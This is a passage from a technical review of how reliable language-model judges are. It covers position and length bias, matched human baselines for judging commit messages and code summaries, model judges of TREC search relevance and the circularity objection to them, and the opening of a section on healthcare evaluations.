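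Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023 with two very similar GPT-3.5 answers to each question. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude on 24%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The problem nearly disappeared when one answer was clearly better. GPT-4 was consistent 98.8% of the time when it compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

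Norman and colleagues report both a flip rate and how strongly a judge leans towards one position. On MT-Bench, the lean ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Kimi K2.5 has a lean of only 0.004 but changes its verdict on 9.5% of pairs, because its flips go in both directions and cancel out.

The lean figures are more useful for comparing judges than as percentages. Norman and colleagues define the lean as the distance between 50% and the first answer's win rate. For a judge that rarely declares ties, the lean can't exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen's lean of 0.192 is about the same as its flip rate of 0.189.

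Test–retest reliability measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt again. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, with an alpha of 0.992 across repeated runs, despite its strong position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with an alpha of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. This combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, is to be expected, because repeating the prompt repeats the order of the answers, so the same bias produces the same verdict. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, even though its verdicts would be useless for comparing answers.

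Repeatability also depends on whether random sampling is turned on. Haldar and Hockenmaier left it on, and their three judges had alphas of only 0.27 to 0.56 across repeated runs on MT-Bench. The best of them, a larger Qwen 3 model, gave the same verdict in all three runs on just 61% of pairs. Turning sampling off removes most of this variation but doesn't make the verdicts more correct. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency between the two answer orders from 65% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to the prompt, but its agreement with the human votes hardly changed.

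Harder questions usually make flips more common. The average flip rate was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2% each.

Flips also explain how the same judge can get two very different scores on the same pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.6% on JudgeBench in the 2026 study but 50.0% under Tan and colleagues' rule, which counts a flip as an error. A judge that flips on a pair is right in exactly one of the two orders, so removing the credit for flips means subtracting half of the 38% flip rate from 67.6%. That gives 48.6%, close to the stricter score even though the prompts differed. A judge that guessed independently in each order would score 25% under the stricter rule, so 50% is better than guessing.

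The direction of a model's position bias changes with the task, so the bias can't be measured once and subtracted. In a small test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But on news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini picked the summary shown second in both orders on 273 pairs, and the one shown first in both orders on only 27.

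The layout of the prompt may be part of the reason. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all of similar length. When the judges had to pick a winner, flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards whichever summary was next to the article. Disagreement between orders fell by 44% to 65% when the judges could answer "equal" and were asked to reflect on each criterion first. The study had no human votes, so we can't tell whether the remaining verdicts were any closer to what a person would choose.

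### Length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether model judges favor padded answers. They took 23 answers that contained lists, had GPT-4 reword the list items, and added the reworded items above the originals, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

By 2026, Norman and colleagues could find almost no length bias in 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. But they used one prompt and one set of questions, and they warn against generalising. Zarei and colleagues at first found a correlation of about 0.25 on their news summaries. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although the average difference was only about 14 words. After they held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the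 longer one still won 57%.

A longer summary may contain more of what matters, so neither correlation can show whether a judge prefers length itself or is judging well. The padding test can distinguish the two because the added text is worthless by design. A developer can run it on a new judge in an afternoon.

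## Code summaries and commit messages compared with one more human rater

A commit message is a short note that programmers attach to a change in a shared codebase, and it should say what changed and why. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 score such messages and concluded that a good prompt could bring the model to human-level proficiency. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-analysed the same scores and found GPT-4 slightly worse than one more human rater at judging the "why" and far worse at judging the "what". The two papers disagree mostly because they compare the humans with different things.

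### The raters

Zeng and colleagues recruited six volunteers, each with more than five years of software development experience. They first scored the same 50 samples, discussed their differences, and then scored the remaining 750 messages independently, from 0 to 4 on each criterion. They fairly represent the people who read commit messages, although they came from outside the projects. They could browse each project's code, whereas GPT-4's prompt contained only the message and the change. This may have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage on "why", since the reason for a change often lies elsewhere in the project.

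He and colleagues used two other datasets. One, from *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,163 summaries, each a short description of what a function does. Nine people with master's degrees in computing, four of whom also had doctorates in software engineering, rated the summaries from 1 to 5, three to a summary. Crupi and colleagues had planned to reuse ratings from 226 developers, but dropped them because the developers' agreement on content adequacy (how well a summary covers what the code does) was only about 0.2 by Krippendorff's alpha. With the nine raters and written guidelines, alpha was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python.

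In the third dataset, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. They have the weakest claim to be experts, and their alpha was only 0.23.

### The matched human baseline

In the original commit-message study, GPT-4's "why" scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the average of the six volunteers' scores. The correlations between pairs of volunteers were all above 0.6. GPT-4 therefore looked similar to another volunteer, though it was compared with an average of six people's scores, which is much less noisy than any one person's.

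An invented example shows how much this helps the judge. Four people score five messages, and each makes one mistake, on a different message.

| Message | Correct score | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

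Any two raters give the same score to three of the five messages, or 60%. The median is always correct. A judge that also makes one mistake matches the median 80% of the time, so it looks 20 percentage points better than the humans although it is equally accurate. A judge that makes two mistakes matches the median 60% of the time and appears to equal the humans.

The fix is to hold out each person in turn and compare their scores with the median of the others. In the example, the median of the remaining three is still always correct, so each human scores 80%, and the judge with two mistakes is clearly worse.

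He and colleagues do this with Krippendorff's alpha. Let $h_{ij}$ be the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$, $l_i$ the judge's score and $K$ the number of raters. The three quantities to compare are

$$\alpha_{HH} = \alpha\big(\{(h_{i1}, \dots, h_{iK})\}_i\big)$$

$$\alpha_{HL} = \alpha\big(\{(\text{median}_j\, h_{ij},\; l_i)\}_i\big)$$

$$\alpha_{ref} = \alpha\big(\{(\text{median}_{k \neq j}\, h_{ik},\; h_{ij})\}_{i,j}\big)$$

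The usual comparison is the raw gap, $\alpha_{HH} - \alpha_{HL}$. The matched gap is $\alpha_{ref} - \alpha_{HL}$. Both are positive when the judge does worse than the humans. The next table gives the results for the judge that performed best in each original study.

| Task and judge | Judge against the median | Humans against each other | Held-out human against the median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
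| Commit messages, "why" (GPT-4) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, "what" (GPT-4) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Java summaries, content adequacy (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Python summaries, content adequacy (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Java readability (Mistral Large) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

On "why", GPT-4 goes from a lead of 0.06 to a deficit of 0.03. He and colleagues also treated it as a seventh rater, without using medians. Its average alpha with one volunteer was 0.65, compared with 0.69 between two volunteers, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.01 to 0.07. GPT-4 was therefore nearly as good as another developer on "why", but much worse on "what".

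Many papers publish only the average agreement between pairs of raters, but a reader can still estimate the matched baseline. If the raters' errors are independent and any two raters correlate at $r$, one rater's correlation with the mean of $k$ others is

$$r_{ref} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/k}}$$

With $r = 0.69$ and five others, the formula gives 0.80, and with $r = 0.23$ and eight others, it gives 0.40. He et al. found 0.78 and 0.40, even though they used medians and alpha instead of means and correlations. In the original study, pairs of volunteers had rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.73 on "what", averaging about 0.67. For that average, the formula gives 0.78, well above GPT-4's 0.65. GPT-4 therefore probably ranked the messages less accurately than another volunteer would have, so its low alpha doesn't come only from scoring too high or too low.

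The matched baseline is not perfectly fair either. The judge is compared with the median of six people and each held-out volunteer with the median of five, which slightly favours the judge. But the volunteers had discussed their disagreements beforehand, which presumably raised their agreement with one another and so favours them. The code summaries had only three raters, so the "median of the rest" is the midpoint between two people, and the matched baseline is barely higher than ordinary human agreement.

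### Items on which people disagree

A single figure for a whole dataset mixes easy items with disputed ones. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) separated them and noticed that language-model judges seem to beat humans on exactly the items that humans dispute. In one task, raters decided whether one sentence follows from another. Where all five human raters agreed, the alpha between the majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet was 0.83, against 1.00 among the humans. Where fewer than four in five raters chose the same label, alpha was 0.37 for the judge and 0.04 among the humans.

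This is weaker evidence about the judge than it seems. When two people give an item different labels, their agreement on that item is zero. A third label may match one of them or neither, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues showed that even a program choosing labels at random can look better than people on items that people label differently.

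He and colleagues found the same reversal in the commit messages. For half of the messages, the highest and lowest of the six "why" scores were at least two points apart. On these disputed messages, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median, while the volunteers had only 0.40 with one another. Compared with the matched baseline of 0.57, GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.24 to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant.

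Matching the target doesn't solve the whole problem, because the volunteers' scores also determined which messages counted as disputed. Some messages are hard to judge, but others are disputed because one volunteer misread something. Selecting disputed messages guarantees low agreement among the volunteers. It doesn't lower GPT-4's result in the same way, because GPT-4's errors played no part in the selection. He and colleagues therefore used three volunteers' scores to identify the disputed messages and only the other three volunteers' scores for the comparison, repeating this for all 20 ways of dividing the six. This reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.03.

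The code summaries have too few raters to divide, so He and colleagues used two raters to determine which summaries were disputed and scored the third as if they were the judge. On content adequacy, this third rater beat the matched human baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30. If an ordinary rater can beat the baseline under this procedure, a model's lead over it is not evidence that the model is better than people at hard cases.

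Selecting messages on which the volunteers agree also exaggerates GPT-4's shortfall on easy items. When all six volunteers give a message the same score, human agreement is 1.00 by definition, which no outsider can reach. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis without using the held-out volunteer's scores to select messages, human agreement on the unanimous "why" messages fell to 0.76. GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower, so part of its shortfall on easy items is real.

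### Newer models and multi-agent judges

GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo are old models, and one would expect newer ones to do better. He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on all three datasets. They also tested two multi-agent methods, which combine several assessments of the same item. In CodeVisionary, several agents each write a report with a score, then negotiate a common score. SE-Jury applies several judging strategies to the same model and merges the verdicts. Both ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini because they need many model calls per item.

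| Alpha with the median human score | Best original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury | Held-out human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, "why" | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Java summaries, content adequacy | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
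| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.19 | 0.56 |
| Java readability | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

None of the five beat the best original judge in more than four of nine comparisons (the study's six criteria, with Java and Python summaries counted separately). All three single models judged "what" better than GPT-4 did, but "why" worse.

Readability is the exception, since both multi-agent methods scored above the held-out human. The differences were not statistically significant in the main analysis, though CodeVisionary's lead became significant when He and colleagues scored it and the held-out student against the same eight raters. But agreement among the students was only 0.23, which left little consensus for a model to match, so these results are weak evidence that negotiation between agents makes a model good at judging code.

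He and colleagues reused the original prompts word for word. For commit messages, the prompt combined worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. Zeng and colleagues had chosen this combination because it worked best for GPT-4 on the same 400 human-written messages that He and colleagues used to compare the judges. The newer models were therefore tested with a prompt that had been chosen for GPT-4 on the test data. This could matter a great deal, since prompting alone had raised GPT-4's rank correlation on "why" from 0.64 to 0.78, though it made no difference on "what". The comparison shows that using a newer model with an old prompt brings no reliable gain, but it doesn't show how well the newer models would do with prompts written for them.

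### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Splitting every result by how much the humans disagreed makes it hard to rank a dozen judges. For that purpose, He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which gives disputed items less weight. It uses three average distances for each item:

- $C_i$, between the scores of two different human raters
- $D_i$, between the judge's score and each human's score
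- $R_i$, between the humans' scores and those of a random scorer, which ignores the item but uses each score as often as the humans do overall

$$w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - C_i), \qquad HCA = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - C_i)}$$

A judge no closer to the humans than the random scorer gets 0, and one as close to them as they are to each other gets 1. In a worked example from the paper, three people score one item 5, 5, 5, a second 4, 4, 3 and a third 1, 3, 5, and the random scorer uses all five scores equally often. The weights come to 2, 0.67 and 0, so the third item drops out. A judge that gives the first two items a 4 gets

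$$HCA = \frac{2(2-1) + 0.67(1.33 - 0.33)}{2(2-0) + 0.67(1.33-0.67)} \approx 0.60$$

On "why", GPT-4 scores 0.87 and the three newer models score between 0.75 and 0.80. QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model from the original study, scores highest at 0.91. He and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini alone, so HCA allows a direct comparison of one agent with several. CodeVisionary raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on "what" from 0.61 to 0.76 but lowered it on "why" from 0.62 to 0.53. SE-Jury lowered both scores.

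On the conciseness of Java summaries, all three newer models score below zero, which is worse than random. They may still be able to recognise a wordy summary. The random scorer copies the humans' overall spread of scores, so a judge can do worse than random just by being much stricter than the humans.

HCA has its own selection problem because it gives more weight to items whose raters happen to agree, and that same agreement sets the standard for a score of 1. A new human rater from the same group should therefore score somewhat below 1, so GPT-4's 0.87 may be closer to human performance than it looks. He and colleagues also warn that a score above 1 means only that the judge is closer to the raters than they are to each other, not that it is more accurate.

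### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person, $j$, and asks for each item whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining raters. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats person $j$ if a statistical test supports

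$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if its winning rate $\omega$, the share of people it beats, is at least 0.5.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is than the human raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge can therefore be somewhat worse than the people it "beats", especially when they are experts. Suppose that, over 100 items, the judge does better than a given person on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65, so that $\rho_j^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.85. If the results for the other raters are the same, the judge passes with an allowance of 0.2 but fails with 0.1.

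Passing the test justifies using the judge instead of recruiting another rater of the same kind for the same task. It doesn't show that the judge's ratings are right, or that it would pass on a different criterion. In a test on images of skin lesions, every model passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o. With plain prompts, none passed the comparison with experts on MT-Bench, despite the well-known claim of parity on that benchmark. None passed on the SummEval news summaries either, but two did when the prompt included four worked examples. Calderon and colleagues attribute this to the examples bringing the models' spread of scores closer to the experts'. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often reduced agreement.

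The test requires the same people to rate many items, which rules out a lot of existing data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether alpha falls by more than a small margin. By default, the judge may increase the disagreement among the three by at most 10%. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompts, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one kind of prompt, while the two GPT-5.6 models passed on about half of the datasets they were tested on.

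Prompting seldom changed whether a judge passed. The prompting methods that Omar and colleagues tried on every model had pass rates between 35% and 41%. Choosing the best prompt for each judge and dataset raised the total to 95 passes out of 201, but this figure is inflated because trying several prompts gives a judge more chances to pass by luck.

One of the datasets has a known correct answer for every image, so it can show whether the test identifies accurate judges. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test is meaningless when the humans hardly agree, because even random labels can pass when human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when alpha is at least 0.2.

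Raters who agree with one another may still be the wrong raters to compare a model with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested a Qwen2.5 model on the SummEval summaries, which experts and crowd workers had scored by different standards. The model's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers. The crowd workers' scores were consistent with one another but didn't distinguish between the systems that wrote the summaries. In the matched comparison, one expert's correlation with the others was 0.76, well above the model's. Part of that gap may arise because the experts, unlike the model, could see each other's earlier scores during a second round of scoring.

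## Search results: agreeing on the ranking of systems while disagreeing on documents

Researchers who test search engines average thousands of document labels into one score per system and compare the scores, so they seldom care whether any single label is right. A language model can therefore disagree with professional assessors about many documents and still rank the systems in nearly the same order. The model and the assessors agree much less on the order of the best systems, and researchers dispute whether a model can fairly judge a system that uses a similar model to rank its results.

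### How TREC scores a search system

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) since 1991. Ian Soboroff of NIST describes the procedure in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024). Every participating system searches the same documents for the same set of requests, called topics, and returns a ranked list for each. NIST pools the documents that any system ranked near the top, and assessors label each one for relevance. Documents outside the pool usually count as irrelevant. The labeling for a typical TREC track (a competition on one kind of search) takes six trained contractors two to four weeks.

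Traditionally, the assessor who labels the documents also created the topic, so they are an authority on what the request meant but not necessarily on its subject.

Each system gets a score based on the labels. A common score, nDCG, is higher when the most relevant documents come first and reaches 1 when the order is as good as possible. nDCG@20 uses only the first 20 results. Systems are ranked by their average score over all topics.

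Assessors disagree with each other about relevance too. Soboroff cites a 1998 paper by Ellen Voorhees, which found that these disagreements don't affect the relative order of the systems. If one person's labels can replace another's, perhaps a model's can as well.

### Labels and rankings side by side

The most widely studied model judge for search is *UMBRELA* (2024), an open-source reproduction of a method Microsoft developed for Bing. It gives GPT-4o a query and a passage and asks for a relevance grade from 0 to 3.

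In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) tested UMBRELA on TREC's 2024 track for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. They scored 77 sets of search results, called runs, once with UMBRELA's labels and once with the assessors', on 27 topics that the assessors had labelled without help from a model. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.89 on nDCG@20, but it averaged only 0.55 when they ranked the runs on one topic at a time. They concluded that UMBRELA could replace the assessors for measuring runs' overall performance.

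The study gave no kappa for individual labels, but *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports both statistics for UMBRELA on five earlier tracks, with the four grades merged into relevant and irrelevant.

The 2025 RAG track had harder topics, written as requests of several sentences. One covered athletes' pay, inclusion, the business of sport and more. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-point scale based on how many parts of the request a passage covers. The organisers replaced GPT-4o with an ensemble of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Qwen3 model and two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. According to TREC (2025), its labels came from a majority vote.

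| Track | Runs | Kappa on labels | Tau on systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 37 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 59 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 63 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Deep Learning 2022 | 60 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Deep Learning 2023 | 35 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| RAG 2024 | 77 | not given | 0.89 |
| RAG 2025 | 46 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

The 2025 tau is calculated from the nDCG@30 scores that Upadhyay and colleagues published for every run. The Deep Learning figures use a different score, MAP@100, so small differences between rows mean little.

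The kappa of 0.18 is lower than the others, but much of the drop probably comes from the longer scale, since ordinary kappa gives no credit for near misses. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.20 with TREC's assessors on four grades and 0.46 after the same labels were merged into two grades. Even so, the 2025 task was hard for every model, as the best of the 36 sets of labels submitted to the track reached only 0.21.

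Wrong labels affect some scores more than others. MRR@10 depends only on where the first relevant passage appears, so one wrong label near the top can change a system's score on a whole topic. On this measure, UMBRELA's tau for the Deep Learning tracks was between 0.77 and 0.87. *NormasTCU* (2026) found a different pattern with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on Brazilian legal searches. The model's relevance labels were too high, and its ranking of systems was usable for nDCG@10 and MRR but not for precision or recall in the first ten results. Anyone relying on a published tau should check that it was calculated for the score they intend to use.

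### Why some errors cancel

Suppose search systems A, B and C each return the same large number of passages, and assessors find 60%, 50% and 40% of them relevant, respectively. A model judge accepts 80% of the relevant passages and 40% of the irrelevant ones, whichever system found them. It therefore accepts 0.8 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% of system A's passages.

| System | Relevant, according to assessors | Judge with equal errors | Judge that favours C |
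|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 56% | 68% |

The judge with equal errors mislabels 30% of all passages and has a kappa of 0.40, but it ranks the systems perfectly. If $t$ is the share of relevant passages that it accepts, $f$ the share of irrelevant ones, and $\bar{H}_s$ the assessors' figure for system $s$, then the judge's average figure is

$$\bar{J}_s = f + (t - f)\,\bar{H}_s$$

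As long as $t$ is greater than $f$ and both are the same for every system, a better system gets a higher score. But the errors shrink the gaps between systems. Here $t - f$ is 0.4, so a ten-point gap becomes a four-point gap. With only 100 passages per system, A would fail to score higher than B about a quarter of the time by chance.

The only change in the last column is that the judge accepts 60% of C's irrelevant passages instead of 40%, perhaps because C chose its passages with a similar model and the two make the same mistakes. This moves C from last place to first and lowers tau from 1 to −0.33, but agreement on labels falls only from 70% to 66%, and kappa from 0.40 to 0.32. Label agreement is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of error, and using more passages would not help.

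Model judges are sometimes stricter than the assessors and sometimes more generous. In one test in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), from Microsoft's work on Bing, the model labeled 44% of documents irrelevant, compared with 33% for TREC's assessors. UMBRELA was more generous than the assessors in 2024. Absolute scores therefore can't be compared across judges. For example, in Balog and colleagues' 2019 data, BM25, an old keyword-matching method, had an nDCG@10 of 0.51 with the assessors' labels and 0.71 with Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

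### The top of the ranking

A high tau is easier to reach when some systems are very bad, since any reasonable judge will rank them below the good ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated tau for only the systems that the assessors ranked highest in the 2024 track. It was 0.85 among the top 60 but 0.51 among the top 20, where UMBRELA and the assessors ordered 24% of pairs of systems differently. The assessors ranked UMBRELA's top system fifth, and UMBRELA ranked theirs sixth.

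The newer ensemble had the same weakness in 2025. Tau was 0.92 over all 46 runs but 0.51 among the assessors' top ten, where it put 11 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. It agreed with the assessors on first and second place.

This matters because researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. But the low figures don't show that a model does worse than another person would. The best systems have similar scores, and the assessors labelled only 27 topics in 2024 and 22 in 2025, so a second team of assessors would surely order some pairs of systems differently too. Neither track had a second team label the same passages, so we don't know how closely two teams of people would agree on the order of the best systems.

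An older experiment by Soboroff shows how a judge can misrank the best systems in particular. In 2001, he and two colleagues picked documents at random from TREC's pools and labelled them relevant. The best systems looked like the worst when scored against those labels. Other researchers later explained that random picks from the systems' results favoured documents that many systems had found. In one year's data, an average of 11 systems had found each relevant document, and only 3 had found each irrelevant one. The best systems lost out because they found relevant documents that the others missed.

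### The circularity objection

Soboroff objects to model judges on the grounds that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem". A search system and a judge both predict which documents are relevant, and the system's score measures how well its predictions match the judge's. If the judge is a language model, a system that runs the same model over the documents will get a perfect score, even where the model is wrong. A better system will lose points wherever it corrects the model's mistakes. The test therefore can't measure performance beyond the judge's own.

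Soboroff acknowledges that human labels also set a ceiling, but he accepts it because search systems are meant to extend what people can do, so human performance is the ideal. He also allows that a model can be a useful judge if it has information that the systems it evaluates lack, such as relevance labels for the test topics.

Soboroff is also one of the authors of the 2024 UMBRELA study, which recommends the practice he argues against.

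Clarke and Dietz note that TREC and similar competitions generally allow any automatic method of re-ranking results, which includes the judge itself. If the judge decides the scores, developers have a strong incentive to build it into their systems.

A team called WaterlooClarke tested this in the 2024 track. It pooled the top results of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best passages in pairs. The resulting run came fifth with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with the assessors'. The team's second run, which is less often mentioned, used a model to re-rank the organisers' baseline. The re-ranking raised the baseline by a similar number of places under both sets of labels, from seventh to third with UMBRELA's and from ninth to fourth with the assessors'.

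The case for model judges rests mainly on the high correlations. Upadhyay and colleagues also found in 2024 that having people correct UMBRELA's grades, or label only the passages it let through, didn't bring the rankings closer to the fully manual one. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised the circularity problem early on and gives two possible replies. The judge may be too expensive to use as a search system, or it may have access to more information than the systems do.

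The first reply is less convincing now that many systems use a method that needs less compute to find a hundred candidates, then have the language model re-rank only those instead of running it on millions of documents. The second reply is stronger, but only for judges that have extra information, and UMBRELA is given only the query and the passage.

Meng and colleagues agree with Soboroff that ranking and judging are the same problem, but they draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that developers can therefore build judges from existing re-rankers. Their re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons, and one with 7 billion parameters equalled UMBRELA's kappa of 0.45 on the 2020 track. These results support the premise Meng and Soboroff share but don't remove the circularity.

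### Direct tests

Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every developer used the judge. They re-ranked the results of all the 2024 systems with UMBRELA's own labels and scored them again.

| Systems compared | Tau, as submitted | Tau, after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five, tau fell to −0.40, though five systems make only ten pairs, of which seven were in the wrong order. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the assessors' labels. Re-ranking had consistently improved the systems' scores with the assessors' labels too, but by far less.

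The inflated scores are the clearest evidence of circularity here. The fall in tau is harder to interpret because giving every system the same final step also makes the systems more alike, so two teams of human assessors would probably agree less about the re-ranked systems too.

Balog and colleagues compared seven rankings made by language models with six "oracle" rankings built from the assessors' labels, one in perfect order and five with deliberate swaps. With the assessors' labels from 2019, the perfect ranking scored 0.89 and the best model ranking 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the perfect ranking scored 0.86 and the best model ranking 0.95, and all seven model rankings beat all six oracles. Tau between Gemini's and the assessors' orderings was 0.60 for the oracles alone and 0.08 when the model rankings were included. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias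 towards rankings made by language models.

The oracles make that conclusion less secure because they are ordered by the same human labels used to score them, including any that another assessor would dispute. This inflates their human scores, and a second assessor would also have marked the "perfect" ranking down. The comparison with BM25 doesn't have this problem. The best model ranking led BM25 by 0.24 with both the assessors' labels and Gemini's, so Gemini raised both scores by about the same amount. However, the model ranking's score was already close to the maximum of 1, which may hide some favouritism.

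Balog and colleagues also tested whether the judge prefers text written by a model. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages and found no such preference. The perfect ranking's score changed from 0.88 to 0.87 on the 2019 topics and from 0.82 to 0.83 on the 2020 topics. Neither difference was significant.

Meng and colleagues tested eight re-rankers from three families as both competitors and judges. Each judge tended to score its own ranking highest. This is almost guaranteed, because a re-ranker sorts passages by its own relevance scores and the judge made from it counts the high-scoring ones as relevant. The judges' scores for other models are more informative. The judges built from the smaller and larger RankLLaMA models each put the other model second. Judges from the two older families also rated a newer family, Rank1, much lower than they rated each other. Rank1 scored low on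 the assessors' labels too, but those labels covered only 71% to 88% of its top ten results, so some relevant passages it found were probably counted as irrelevant.

Using several models as judges may weaken the effect. In the 2025 track, the organisers' baseline ordered its results with a Qwen3 model, and the judging ensemble included a related Qwen3 model. The baseline ranked seventh with both the assessors' labels and the ensemble's. This is only one system, though, and the other models in the ensemble could outvote Qwen3.

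## Health advice judged by clinicians and other health specialists

Clinicians often disagree about whether a piece of health advice is good enough, so their verdicts are an inconsistent standard for testing a model judge. Most published figures still show high agreement between models and clinicians. In the fairest comparisons, a good model judge agrees with clinicians' overall verdicts nearly as well as another clinician does, but the gap is wider on safety and on how well the advice suits the situation.

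### What 134 studies add up to

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, searched five databases for papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 541 records and kept 134 studies after removing duplicates and anything that was not original research in English using a model judge on a healthcare task. Seven of the studies were published in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

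Thirteen of the studies reported raw agreement with experts, ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83. Ten reported Cohen's kappa, ranging from 0.59 to 0.88.

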